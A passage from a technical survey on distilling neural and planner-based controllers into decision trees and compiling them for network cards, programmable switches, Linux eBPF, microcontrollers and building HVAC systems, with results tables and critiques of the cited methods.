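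Meng and colleagues tested the converted trees on 16 servers and one switch, using traffic patterns from web search and data mining. The trees performed within 2% of the original networks, which had improved on older methods by up to 48%. They made decisions 26.8 times faster than the networks, in about 2.3 milliseconds.

The trees were fast enough to schedule flows that the neural network was too slow to reach, so in this case the tree outperformed the network it was distilled from. On the data-mining traffic, individual scheduling covered 33% more flows and 46% more of the data. Letting the tree schedule medium-sized flows as well shortened average completion time by 1.5% on one traffic pattern and 4.4% on the other, with improvements of up to 8% for the medium flows themselves. The tree achieved this even though its training data contained no decisions about medium flows.

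Meng and colleagues also put the tree for long flows on a SmartNIC, a network card with programmable processors, using about 1,000 lines of code. Each decision took 9.37 microseconds on average. This is far above RL-CC's limit, but a scheduler doesn't have to react on every round trip. They call the test preliminary and didn't compare the tree with other schedulers on the card.

### A tree of formulas for TCP

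Outside the data centre, most connections use TCP, the standard protocol for reliable delivery, and its congestion control usually runs in the operating system. Researchers have trained controllers for TCP too, but *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) still describes the learned policies as difficult to reason about. In *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried to make a controller both fast and readable by distilling a neural network into formulas.

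Their teacher follows the design of Aurora, a neural controller that sets a new sending rate at regular intervals from three measurements of delay and delivery. The search for a student works by trial and error:

1. Run the teacher and record its observations and actions.
2. Put together random rules from arithmetic, logical tests, and operators such as the slope of a measurement over recent steps.
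3. Score each rule by how closely its actions match the teacher's.
4. Alter and trim the best rules, and repeat.

The resulting tree's tests can contain formulas, so a single test can check whether delay is rising. Unlike an ordinary tree, it also keeps a flag between steps that records whether the connection is recovering from congestion.

Sharan and colleagues could explain their tree test by test. It raises the rate if all the measurements are stable, and raises it more slowly if delay starts to climb. If the delay shows serious congestion, the tree cuts the rate and sets the flag. The flag leads to a separate set of tests for recovery, and it resets once the network is stable again. This is much closer to a rule an engineer might write than anything in RL-CC, although the explanation is their own and no outside engineers tried to use it.

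One tree couldn't handle every network well, so they built a second version. They divided network conditions into four groups by how well the teacher did in them, trained a new teacher for each group and distilled each teacher into a tree. A simple classifier chooses among the four trees while the connection runs. The table shows their results in an emulated network with a capacity of 30 megabits per second and some random packet loss. The last column gives the squared error (lower is better) against the ideal rate on a link that alternates between 20 and 40 megabits per second.

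| Controller | Decision time (µs) | Throughput with random loss (Mbps) | Error on changing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 864 | 27.55 | 53.22 |
| Aurora with 95% of weights removed | 703 | 25.97 | 103.53 |
| Single formula tree | 23 | 28.40 | 85.03 |
| Four formula trees | 37 | 28.55 | 43.83 |
| CUBIC (hand-written) | under 10 | 1.27 | 126.07 |

The trees were much faster than Aurora and got slightly more from the lossy link, where CUBIC did very badly because it treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion. On the changing link, the single tree was clearly worse than its teacher, and only the four trees together beat it. The four trees are harder to read than the single tree, although they have similar structures and differ mostly in their numbers.

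A small neural network written as plain code might be far faster than the speed figures suggest. Removing 95% of Aurora's weights cut its arithmetic from 1,488 operations to 74, close to the 63 that the four trees need, but its decision time fell by only a fifth. Most of the 864 microseconds must therefore come from the software around the network. RL-CC's feed-forward network took 17 microseconds on a much weaker processor, though it was a different network.

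Sharan and colleagues also tested whether the formulas themselves improve performance. They distilled Aurora into a network half its size, which cut the average return from 832 to 641. They then distilled that network into formulas, which scored 687. This recovered about a quarter of the loss, which suggests that the formulas' form helps a little. They tested only in simulation and emulation, and left fairness between connections to future work. That is a serious omission because a connection can easily perform well by taking capacity from others.

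### What runs on the cards now

RL-CC is not among the algorithms NVIDIA supplies ready to use. NVIDIA's *Congestion Control Infrastructure*, part of its 2026 documentation, lists two: DCQCN, for compatibility with older systems, and ZTR-RTT. ZTR-RTT was already the default for RDMA over Ethernet in 2024, according to NVIDIA's *ZTR RTT Congestion Control Algorithm Overview*. Like RL-CC, it relies on round-trip times, but it is a conventional rule. NVIDIA's *ZTR-RTT CC Algorithm* describes it as adding to the rate when the network is clear and cutting the rate by a percentage when the network is congested.

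An operator could still load a tree as a custom algorithm. NVIDIA's programming guide for the cards, *DOCA PCC*, explains how to do this on the BlueField-3 and later models. The operator compiles the algorithm for the card's processor, changes a firmware setting and restarts the machine. The DOCA PCC library can run the custom algorithm alongside a default one for comparison, so an operator could try a tree without committing the whole network to it. No known report describes anyone running RL-CC in production this way.

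Trees still suit the hardware better than neural networks do. Khalilov and colleagues report that the processor on ConnectX-8, two generations after the card in the RL-CC tests, also has no floating-point hardware, and that the standard interface gives a custom algorithm only 48 bytes per flow for its own data. Swift needs a square root and several divisions, and they had to rewrite its arithmetic to bring it down to about 1.1 microseconds per event. A set of trees needs only comparisons and a few additions. But the rewritten Swift is also fast enough, and all eleven algorithms they implemented are hand-written. Since these rules already fit on the card, a tree is worth deploying only if it controls traffic better than they do.

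Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, who also worked on RL-CC, have since trained boosted trees without a neural teacher in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method starts with a simple policy and adds a small tree at each training step to increase the policy's reward. In games with clearly defined inputs, such as positions on a grid or a football pitch, the trees often beat neural networks, and they handled noisy or unfamiliar inputs better. One reason is that a tree's output stays within the range seen in training, while a network can produce extreme values. This would be useful on a network card, but the experiments were on games and control problems. The method also adds trees for as long as training continues, while RL-CC's card had room for about ten. The paper leaves pruning and compressing the set of trees to future work.

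## Compiling trees for switches, operating-system kernels and microcontrollers

RL-CC's trees run on a network card as a short list of comparisons and additions. A network switch can't run such a list at full speed, an operating-system kernel accepts only code that it can check for safety, and a microcontroller may have only a few kilobytes of free memory. Engineers therefore compile a tree differently for each.

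Most published systems that put trees on switches or in kernels are classifiers rather than controllers. Both kinds of tree are compiled the same way, so the classifiers show what size of tree fits on a device, but their accuracy figures don't measure how much return a distilled controller would keep.

### A switch runs tables

A programmable switch, such as one built on Intel's Tofino chip, sends each packet through a fixed sequence of stages. Each stage holds match-action tables, whose entries pair a pattern with an action. If a field of the packet matches the pattern, the switch carries out the action, such as dropping the packet or writing a number that later stages can read. The first Tofino has 12 stages and can add, subtract and shift numbers, but it can't multiply, divide, loop or handle fractions. According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *An Efficient Design of Intelligent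 Network Data Plane*, any program that compiles for such a chip runs at the full speed of the switch, so the difficulty is making the tree fit within these limits.

The most direct encoding uses one table per level of the tree. In the invented bitrate tree, which tests the buffer against 8 seconds and then the throughput against 1,000 or 3,000 kbps, one stage compares the buffer with 8 and records the next node. The following stage looks up that node, compares the throughput with the node's cut-off, and writes the bitrate. *pForest* (2019) and SwitchTree, which classify traffic with random forests (groups of trees that vote), work this way. Every level takes at least one stage, so a switch has too few stages for a deep tree. It is unclear how well these two systems run on real switches. Zhou and colleagues describe both as tested only on a software switch and impossible to deploy on hardware,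 but *pForest* reports a prototype for Tofino.

Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) avoid the limit on depth in *IIsy* by using one table per input and a final lookup. For the bitrate tree, the buffer table gives code 0 below 8 seconds and code 1 otherwise. The throughput table gives code 0 below 1,000 kbps, 1 from there up to 3,000, and 2 above that. The final table turns each pair of codes into a bitrate:

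| Buffer code | Throughput code | Bitrate (kbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,850 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,850 |
| 1 | 2 | 4,300 |

The switch can look up all the inputs at once, so even a very deep tree takes only two steps, but this encoding can use a lot of memory. This tree has four leaves but six combinations of codes, and the gap widens quickly as inputs are added. A tree of depth six has up to 63 splits. If nine inputs share them equally, each input has seven cut-offs and therefore eight codes, which makes 8⁹, or about 134 million, combinations for a tree with 64 leaves. Jafri, Rao and colleagues make this calculation in *Leo* to show that IIsy's encoding doesn't scale. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025) reports that one tree with ten inputs, trained on images of digits, would need more than 300 billion entries. Its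 own system, ACORN, spreads the levels of a tree over several switches, and each packet carries its position in the tree from one switch to the next.

Zheng and colleagues' own measurements look far better. Their tree for detecting attacks used five inputs, three stages and 2.5% as much memory as a standard switching program. The two accounts are compatible because Zheng and colleagues measured particular trees with few inputs, while Jafri and colleagues reserve enough memory for every possible tree of a given depth, so that an operator can load a different one without restarting the switch.

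### What a cut-off costs in ternary memory

Ordinary memory matches exact values, so a table for a 16-bit input might need 65,536 entries. Switches also have ternary memory (TCAM), where each position in an entry is 0, 1 or a star that matches either, so one entry can cover many values. But the first Tofino has only about a twentieth as much ternary memory as ordinary memory, so engineers try to use few ternary entries.

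On a four-bit field, which can hold 0 to 15, the test "x is at most 9" takes two entries. The entry 0\*\*\* matches 0 to 7, and 100\* matches 8 and 9. Engineers call these prefix entries because the fixed digits come before the stars. The test "x is at most 7" would take only one entry, so moving a cut-off to a round binary number can save memory if the tree still performs well.

A range bounded at both ends needs more entries. To match 1 to 14 on the same field, the switch needs six: 0001, 001\*, 01\*\*, 10\*\*, 110\* and 1110. In general, a range on a field of $w$ bits can need up to $2w-2$ prefix entries, which is 30 for a 16-bit field. Real rules often need an intermediate number. *Algorithms for Packet Classification* (Gupta and McKeown, 2001) gives the example of a packet rule with the range 34 to 9,339, which needs 17 entries.

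When a leaf depends on several inputs, the numbers of entries needed for each input multiply, because each entry has to match all the inputs at once. In an example from Zhou and colleagues with three 8-bit inputs, one leaf needs the first input to be between 65 and 102 and the third to be at least 10, and accepts any value of the second. These conditions take eight, six and one entries, so the leaf takes 8 × 6 × 1 = 48. With three 16-bit inputs, a single leaf can take up to 30³, or 27,000, entries.

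Better encodings reduce both the number of entries a range needs and the multiplication. Rottenstreich, Cohen and colleagues prove in *Exact Worst-Case TCAM Rule Expansion* that $w$ entries are enough for any range on $w$ bits, which cuts the worst case for a 16-bit field from 30 entries to 16. Such savings are possible because entries can overlap and the switch uses the first one that matches. For the range 1 to 14, an engineer can list 0000 and 1111 as "outside" and then four stars as "inside", which takes three entries instead of six.

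NetBeacon, built by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this multiplication of table entries. Like IIsy, it has a table per input, but it chooses the codes so that each leaf needs only one entry in the final table. If the tree compares an input with 25, 65 and 103, the code has one digit per cut-off, which is 1 if the input is below that cut-off. The four possible codes are then 111, 011, 001 and 000. A leaf that requires a value below 65 matches \*11, where \* stands for either digit, and one that requires 65 to 102 matches 001. For the whole six-leaf example, encoding the ranges directly takes 144 entries, while NetBeacon's tables take about 20. However, NetBeacon needs a wider lookup key, with a digit for every distinct cut-off in the tree.

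### Deeper trees, and replacing them while traffic flows

Leo is a compromise between one table per level and one table per input. It handles splits in groups of three, a node and its two children. Each stage makes all three comparisons at once and uses the results to choose the next group, so it covers two levels of the tree. Because a packet reaches only one group per stage, the switch needs just three comparison units in each stage, which it loads with that group's inputs and cut-offs.

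Jafri and colleagues compared the three designs on Tofino with ten inputs. They wrote their own versions of the rival systems, in part because SwitchTree's published code didn't compile for the hardware. The table gives the deepest tree guaranteed to fit in each design, whatever the tree's shape.

| Encoding | Ordinary memory | Ternary memory |
|---|---|---|
| One table per level (pForest, SwitchTree) | 5 | 10 |
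| One table per input (IIsy) | 5 | 10 |
| Groups of three splits (Leo) | 10 | 13 |

For trees of depth five stored in ordinary memory, the per-input design needed 1.9 million entries and Leo needed 182. Leo can hold trees up to depth 22 if they have at most 1,024 leaves. Applying a tree with 1,024 leaves takes about 500 nanoseconds, roughly 500 times faster than sending the packet to the switch's general-purpose processor and running the tree there.

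Operators who retrain a model need to replace its tree without stopping traffic. With both IIsy and Leo, they can do this by rewriting table entries, without changing the switch's program. However, a packet that arrives during the rewrite could follow the top of the old tree into the bottom of the new one. Leo avoids this by keeping two copies of the tree, which doubles the memory. The operator writes the new tree into the idle copy and then changes one stored number to send all later packets to it. Avoiding a mixture of trees would matter even more for a controller, because the mixture could produce an action that neither tree would.

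Deeper trees classified better. On CICIDS-2017, a public set of recorded attacks, Leo's best tree had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 in ternary memory, compared with 0.94 for both older designs. But Jacobs and colleagues found the Heartbleed shortcut in this data set, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a tree would detect real attacks.

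Zheng and colleagues made up for small trees in another way. A forest of 14 trees on the switch was 97.8% accurate at detecting attacks. When the switch passed every case with a confidence below 70% to a server with 200 trees, accuracy rose to 99.3%, close to the 99.5% the server achieved alone. An engineer could split a controller in the same way and leave unusual situations to the neural teacher, although those situations often need a faster response than a server can give.

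The inputs can be harder to fit on a switch than the tree. A packet's header gives its size and port numbers, but many useful inputs, such as the average gap between packets, depend on the history of the connection. Adding such inputs raised accuracy by 11% to 43% in three of Zhou and colleagues' tasks. The switch can't divide to get an average, so NetBeacon can instead compare a running total with the cut-off multiplied by the number of packets, a product that an engineer calculates in advance. The switch must still store the totals for every connection. *SpliDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2026) reports that storing four numbers for each of 65,000 connections fills an entire Tofino stage.

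SpliDT reduces this memory use by dividing the tree into parts that run on successive stretches of a connection. Each part has its own inputs and reuses the memory of the part before. A small control packet recirculates through the switch to start each new part, and these packets used at most 0.05% of the bandwidth. The trees could use up to five times as many history-based inputs as NetBeacon or Leo. A tree for congestion control would also need history, since RL-CC's inputs include each connection's past rates.

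### Distilled trees in switches that only classify

All of these switch systems classify traffic, and none runs a distilled control policy, though some use distillation. Mousika, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, can distil a random forest into a single tree for a switch. *Metis*, published by Zhang, Huang and colleagues in 2023, turns text-matching rules from security software into a recurrent neural network, then distils that network into a forest of trees with which network devices label packets by their contents. It is a different system from the 2020 framework of the same name, which converts Pensieve and AuTO.

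*Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Path Selection for Programmable Networks* (2025) describes a controller that runs inside a switch, where it both learns which paths to send traffic along and chooses among them. It directly adjusts the probability of choosing each path, without a tree or a neural teacher.

A distilled controller would fit on a switch only if it had few inputs. AuTO's trees take more than a hundred each, while Leo allows at most 15 inputs and the largest single tree that Zheng and colleagues fitted used 60. RL-CC probably has few enough. IIsy supports boosted trees like RL-CC's by giving each tree its own table of weights and adding up the results, so a switch should be able to do the calculation. The difficulty would be getting the inputs to the switch, because the sending card measures the round-trip times and would have to put them in the packets.

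### Kernels accept code that passes a check

The kernel is the part of an operating system that handles memory, disks and network traffic, and a fault in it can stop the whole machine. Linux lets engineers add small programs to a running kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how this works. When someone loads a program, a component called the verifier analyses it by following the paths it could take. If the program passes, the kernel compiles it into native machine instructions and attaches it to an event, such as the arrival of a packet. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that a program uses memory safely and always finishes.

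A tree suits these rules well. It needs no loops, it finishes after at most as many tests as it has levels, and it can avoid fractions, which matters because eBPF has no floating-point arithmetic. The bitrate tree becomes three lines of code:

```
if (buffer_ms < 8000)
    return throughput_kbps < 1000 ? 300 : 1200;
return throughput_kbps < 3000 ? 1850 : 4300;
```

The buffer is in milliseconds here, so that a fraction of a second is still a whole number.

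A single tree with 200 leaves has only 200 paths to check. Boosted trees are harder, because any path through one tree can be followed by any path through the next. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, combined paths, and the verifier can handle them only if it can detect that most lead to equivalent states. Engineers can avoid the branches altogether by using trees that apply the same test at every node on a level. CatBoost, which Fuhrer and colleagues used to train RL-CC's trees, builds such trees by default. A tree of depth four then needs four comparisons, and their yes-or-no results form a four-digit binary number that gives the address of one of 16 stored outputs.

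The verifier also rejects some safe programs, because it tracks program values only approximately. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) shows that the standard verifier can waste effort on branches that can never run, and can reject a program for a fault in one of them. The paper's improved version skips these branches. It accepted five safe programs that the standard one had rejected, and checked a test program modelled on a decision tree in 10 steps, however many branches the unreachable part had. A compiled tree might contain unreachable branches if rounding gives two nearby cut-offs the same value. Other researchers let the person loading a program supply a proof that it is safe, but *Keel* reports 13 bugs in the kernel code that checks such proofs, and some of them could let unsafe programs through.

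Two published systems run trees this way, both as classifiers. *A flow-based IDS using Machine Learning in eBPF* (2021) describes an intrusion detector whose tree classifies each packet using the whole history of its connection. *When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* (2024) describes a system that isolates parts of the kernel from each other and uses a tree to infer what kind of object occupies a piece of kernel memory. The system uses a tree partly because the time per decision is predictable, and the paper describes a single tree as more practical in eBPF than a random forest or boosted trees.

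The better-developed example of control in the kernel uses neural networks. *LiteFlow* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) handles congestion control, flow scheduling and load balancing. It makes decisions inside the kernel and keeps tuning the model outside it. Compared with earlier systems, it raised the goodput of congestion control by 44.4%, and long flows finished 33.7% sooner with flow scheduling and 56.7% sooner with load balancing. A server's processor is much faster than a network card's, so the argument that only a tree can run fast enough is weaker here.

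An engineer can update a tree in eBPF without interrupting traffic in two ways. One is to load a new program, which the kernel can swap in for the old one in a single step. The other is to keep the splits in a table that programs outside the kernel can edit, so the program that walks through the tree stays the same and doesn't have to pass the verifier again. But editing the table while packets are arriving raises the same problem as on a switch, so it is safer to fill a second table and swap it in.

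### Whole-number cut-offs on microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a small chip that combines a processor with its memory and runs devices such as thermostats and motor drives. It keeps the program and its constants in flash memory, which survives a loss of power, and its working values in RAM, which is usually much smaller. Many microcontrollers have no hardware for handling fractions and must do so in software, which is slow, so engineers convert a tree's cut-offs to whole numbers.

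Converting a cut-off to a whole number loses nothing when the input is a raw sensor reading. For example, if a temperature sensor reports 0 to 4,095 for the range from 0 to 50 °C, the test "at most 21.5 °C" becomes "at most 1,760.85". Readings are whole numbers, so "at most 1,760" always gives the same answer. A calculated input, such as an average of recent temperatures, can fall between whole numbers. An engineer can store it in fixed-point form, in units of 1/256 of a degree, which turns 21.5 into 5,504. Rounding to these units can shift a cut-off by up to 1/512 of a degree, so the compiled tree and the original can disagree for temperatures very close to it. That may happen more often than the small shift suggests, because a thermostat tends to hold the temperature near its own cut-offs.

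A tree takes little memory. Each split needs about one byte to identify the input, two for the cut-off and two for the position of the next node. A tree with 200 leaves has 199 splits, so with a byte for each leaf's action it takes about 1.2 kilobytes of flash. In RAM, the program needs only the current inputs and its position in the tree.

A small neural network can be as compact as a tree. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) measured tiny control networks on a development board with a 128 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 processor. They took 536 bytes to 7.5 kilobytes of flash and 40 to 304 bytes of RAM. The smallest, with two layers of two neurons each, balances a pole on a cart, and the largest flies a quadrotor drone. A 200-leaf tree falls within the same flash range. Trees therefore save a lot of memory compared with a full-size network like Pensieve, but little or no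 memory compared with a network designed to be tiny.

These networks were not distilled into trees, and published measurements of a distilled control tree on an ordinary microcontroller are hard to find. The closest are the measurements of RL-CC on its network card.

A tree could also save only a limited amount of energy on the Cortex-M33 board. The board drew 0.69 milliwatts while running the pole-balancing network 50 times a second, and 1.04 milliwatts while running the drone network 100 times a second. Each decision by one of the tiny networks used between 0.25 and 3.67 microjoules. If the pole network used the least energy per decision and the drone network the most, they account for about 0.01 and 0.37 milliwatts of the board's power. In that case, even a tree that used no energy would cut power by about 2% for the pole and a third for the drone.

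## Extracting and checking a tree for heating and cooling a building

Researchers extract trees for buildings mainly because the people in charge want to know what a controller will do before they install it, and a program can check a tree leaf by leaf. A building doesn't need a tree for speed, as a network card does, because a heating controller has minutes to make each decision.

### Comfort against energy

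Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for more than half of buildings' energy demand in developed countries, according to *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024). Most buildings control HVAC with if-then rules and simple feedback loops, which react to current conditions without planning ahead.

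A learned controller often chooses setpoints, or target temperatures, for each zone of a building. Heating starts when the zone's temperature falls below the heating setpoint, and cooling starts when it rises above the cooling setpoint. The best setpoints depend on the weather, the number of people inside and how fast the building gains and loses heat. For example, a room that must reach 20 °C by 8 a.m. needs heating earlier after a cold night than after a mild one.

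An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, describe a way to extract and check a tree for this job. They score each 15-minute step by

$$r = -w_e E - (1 - w_e)\,D$$

where $D$ is the number of degrees by which the zone is outside its comfort range, which is 20 to 23.5 °C in winter. $E$ stands in for energy use and is the distance between the chosen setpoint and the one that turns the equipment off. When people are present, $w_e$ is 0.01. A zone at 19 °C then loses 0.99 points per step for discomfort, while a heating setpoint of 22 °C loses only 0.07 (if 15 °C counts as off). When the building is empty, $w_e$ is 1 and comfort counts for nothing.

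Learned controllers often beat fixed rules in simulation, but few buildings use them. *Learning Near-optimal Decision Rules for Energy Efficient Building Control* attributes the slow uptake of advanced control to operators being used to simple rules they can tune on site. In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (2025), Razzano, Brandi and colleagues add that HVAC professionals want to check a strategy against physics before they trust it. Many building automation systems would also need custom work or new hardware to run a neural network, but they already run if-then rules.

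### From building records to a tree

An and colleagues copied a planner, not a neural policy like Pensieve. A neural network predicts the zone's next temperature, and at every step a search procedure uses those predictions to look for a good setpoint. The search is random, so the planner is unpredictable as well as opaque. When An and colleagues simulated one day ten times with identical weather, the planner at one point had a more than 10% chance of choosing a heating setpoint of 15 °C and a more than 10% chance of choosing 22 °C.

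They convert the planner into a tree in six steps:

1. Train the network on the building's records. Its inputs are the zone temperature, the setpoints, the outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunshine and the number of people.
2. Draw a set of conditions from the records and add a little random noise to each value.
3. For those conditions, generate 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, each covering 20 steps (five hours). Predict the outcome of each sequence with the network, and take the first setpoint of the sequence with the highest total reward.
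4. Repeat the search many times for the same conditions and keep the setpoint that comes up most often.
5. Fit a CART tree, with no limit on its depth, to the conditions and the chosen setpoints.
6. Check the tree and correct the leaves that fail.

Drawing from the records saves a lot of time, since running one search for each combination of five inputs at 20 levels each would take 444 hours. An and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough for the tree to reach its best performance in both of their test cities. Each example took 16.8 seconds to produce, so all 100 took 28 minutes.

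Unlike DAgger, this method never runs the tree to find out which states it reaches. The noise covers only conditions close to the recorded ones, and the records reflect how the old controller ran the building.

### Three properties

An and colleagues ask for three properties. Let $s$ be the zone temperature, $d$ the other conditions, $\pi(s,d)$ the setpoint that the tree outputs, and $\underline{z}$ and $\overline{z}$ the lower and upper ends of the comfort range:

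$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{(1)}\quad \Pr\left[\underline{z} \le s_t \le \overline{z}\right] > l \quad \text{for the states that follow a comfortable start}\\
&\text{(2)}\quad \text{if } s > \overline{z}, \text{ then } \pi(s,d) < s\\
&\text{(3)}\quad \text{if } s < \underline{z}, \text{ then } \pi(s,d) > s
\end{aligned}$$

The building manager chooses the threshold $l$. Properties 2 and 3 require the controller to push the temperature in the right direction but don't specify how strongly, because a strong response can overshoot. If a zone is half a degree too warm while the weather is cooling it quickly, the lowest possible setpoint could leave it too cold 15 minutes later.

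A program can check properties 2 and 3 one leaf at a time, even though there are infinitely many possible conditions. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of conditions, and the tests on the path to the leaf set the sides of that box.

### One leaf by hand

In an invented example, a leaf of a winter tree gives a heating setpoint of 17 °C. The path to it has four tests: zone temperature at most 21.3 °C, outdoor temperature at most 4 °C, zone temperature at most 18.6 °C, and more than two people present.

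The check starts with no limits on any input and applies the tests in order. The first limits the zone temperature to at most 21.3 °C, and the third lowers this limit to 18.6 °C. The finished box holds every situation with a zone temperature of 18.6 °C or below, an outdoor temperature of 4 °C or below and at least three people, whatever the humidity, wind and sunshine. The whole box is colder than 20 °C, so property 3 applies, and the setpoint has to be higher than every zone temperature in the box, which means above 18.6 °C. The 17 °C setpoint therefore fails, and it would leave three people in a room at 18 °C without heating.

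The correction replaces the leaf's setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, 21.75 °C, or 22 °C if setpoints have to be whole numbers. The new value passes the check, and the rest of the tree does not change.

The published algorithm seems to miss some leaves it should check because, as printed, it checks a leaf only if the leaf's whole box is outside the comfort range. Suppose another leaf covers zone temperatures from 19 to 21 °C and has a setpoint of 19 °C. At 19.5 °C the zone is too cold and the setpoint is below the zone temperature, which breaks property 3, but the algorithm would skip the leaf because part of its box is comfortable. An and colleagues seem to have meant to include such leaves, judging by their description in words. To catch them, the program has to check the part of each box that is too cold, which here means requiring a setpoint of at least 20 °C. Without this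 check, the claimed 100% guarantee doesn't hold.

Property 1 concerns what happens later, so An and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw comfortable states from the noisy records, look up the tree's setpoint, predict the next temperature with the network, and count how often the zone stays comfortable. They argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking many steps ahead. This is true if no state leads to a failure, but not for percentages. For example, if a zone is comfortable in two successive states and then too cold, both comfortable states lead to a failure within two steps, but the one-step count includes only the second.

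The estimates of about 95% therefore apply to single steps, not whole afternoons. If failures occurred independently in 5.4% of steps, the rate in one of the test cities, only about a third of five-hour periods would be comfortable throughout. Failures probably cluster, so the real share should be higher.

### What the tree saved in simulation

An and colleagues tested the trees in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, on a five-zone building of 463 square metres. They simulated January in Pittsburgh and Tucson, which have very different climates. They compared the trees with the building's default rules, the planner, and their earlier planner, CLUE, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

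| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected because a cold zone got no heating | 0 | 88 |
| Leaves corrected because a warm zone got no cooling | 0 | 0 |
| Steps predicted to stay comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Tree's saving over the default rules (kWh in the month) | 149.6 | 71.8 |
| CLUE's saving over the default rules (kWh in the month) | 129.6 | 32.5 |

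An and colleagues report that the trees save 68.4% more energy than CLUE. This is roughly the average of a 15% gain in Pittsburgh and a 121% gain in Tucson, where CLUE had saved very little. Across both cities, the trees saved 221 kWh and CLUE saved 162 kWh, a gain of 37%. These percentages compare savings, so the difference in total energy use is much smaller. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average. The researchers attribute the results to removing the planner's randomness, since the tree always uses the planner's most frequent choice.

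A decision took 0.19 milliseconds with the tree, 213 with the planner and 326 with CLUE. All three are negligible next to a 15-minute step, so the difference matters only if the building's computer is too weak to run the planner.

The check was worthwhile in Tucson, where one leaf in 19 would have left a cold zone without heating. A tree with 1,646 leaves is hardly readable, although An and colleagues call their trees fully interpretable. The trees are probably also much larger than necessary, because 100 examples were enough for full performance and a tree fitted to 100 examples has at most 100 leaves.

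### Neural controllers turned into rules

Razzano and colleagues distilled a neural policy into rules short enough to print. Their network controlled the central cooling of a simulated five-zone office in Turin. Every half hour it set the temperature of the chilled water, the opening of the water valve and the damper that lets in outside air. They fitted a separate tree to each action, with 7, 9 and 6 leaves, and compared the result with two standard control sequences from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers.

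| Controller | Electricity in July (kWh) | Of which fan (kWh) | Temperature violations (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 1,179 | 213 | 9.9 |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 1,146 | 179 | 14.8 |
| Neural network | 938 | 71 | 0.6 |
| Extracted rules | 967 | 73 | 4.1 |

The rules used 3% more electricity than the network and about 16% less than Guideline 36. They lost more of the network's advantage in comfort than in electricity use, but they still had fewer than half as many comfort violations as either standard sequence.

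The test favoured the trees, because they learned from the network's decisions in the same simulated July in which they then ran, and they received perfect forecasts of the outdoor temperature up to four hours ahead. Even so, the rules didn't always match the network. The rule for the warmest chilled water, 14 °C, never applied, because its conditions never arose when the rules were in control.

Printing the rules lets an engineer question them. One branch sets the water to 12.5 °C if the outdoor temperature is forecast to be above 23 °C in four hours, and to 11 °C otherwise. Most engineers would expect colder water ahead of hotter weather. The forecast may be a proxy for the time of day, since a cool forecast is most likely early in the morning, when the system has to cool the building before people arrive. If so, the rule could make the water colder than necessary on a cool afternoon.

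Rules tuned to one building may not suit another. Piscitelli, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting a transferable rule-based controller from deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested this with a heat pump and a hot-water tank. They combined rules from several neural controllers into one set and ran it, unchanged, in eight simulated scenarios with different climates, occupancy and tank sizes. In every scenario, it used at least 7% less energy than a standard controller. On average, it achieved 74% of the savings of networks trained specially for each scenario, so an installer could get most of the savings without retraining.

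The heat pump maker Daikin funded the work on uneven trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, which argues that companies are reluctant to use neural controllers partly because customers may ask for an explanation. A few splits were enough in this case, partly because the controller uses only the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit to choose among five power levels. The test covered 14 simulated days.

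In an older example, Cho and Park (2021) reduced a neural controller for a cooling system to a tree at most four questions deep. The neural controller cut energy use by 31.9% over three days. Razzano and colleagues report a 1.2% gap between the network and the rules in a later study by Cho and Park's team.

Trees can also describe a controller already in service. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained neural controllers for a battery using three months of data from a campus office building. They had no usable description of the existing controller's logic, so they fitted a tree to its recorded behaviour.

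### What simulation leaves out

The simulation doesn't include valves that stick or occupants who prop windows open. Property 3 guarantees that the setpoint is above the temperature of a cold room, but not that the radiator works.

A simulator built from a building's logs can misrepresent the effect of a control action. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, trained a neural controller for hotel cooling in such a simulator. The old controller had opened the chilled-water valve when a room was hot, so open valves and hot rooms appeared together in the logs. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. Ali and colleagues stopped using the simulator and now train directly on the recorded transitions.

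An and colleagues' method could have the same fault in a real building, because its network learns from the same kind of records. The estimate for property 1 wouldn't reveal the fault, because it uses the network's predictions. Properties 2 and 3 don't depend on the network, so they would still hold.

Ali and colleagues have so far run their controller only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where it logs recommendations that nobody carries out. They conclude from a 60-day replay that it is fit to take control, but that only a trial in which it does so can show whether it works better than the old controller.

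### Trials in real rooms

No known report describes an occupied building controlled by a tree distilled from a neural policy. The trials in real rooms used rules extracted from model predictive control, which plans with an explicit model of the building. *Experimental investigation of model predictive control-based rules for a radiantly cooled office* (May-Ostendorp, Henze and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of such rules in a physical test cell.

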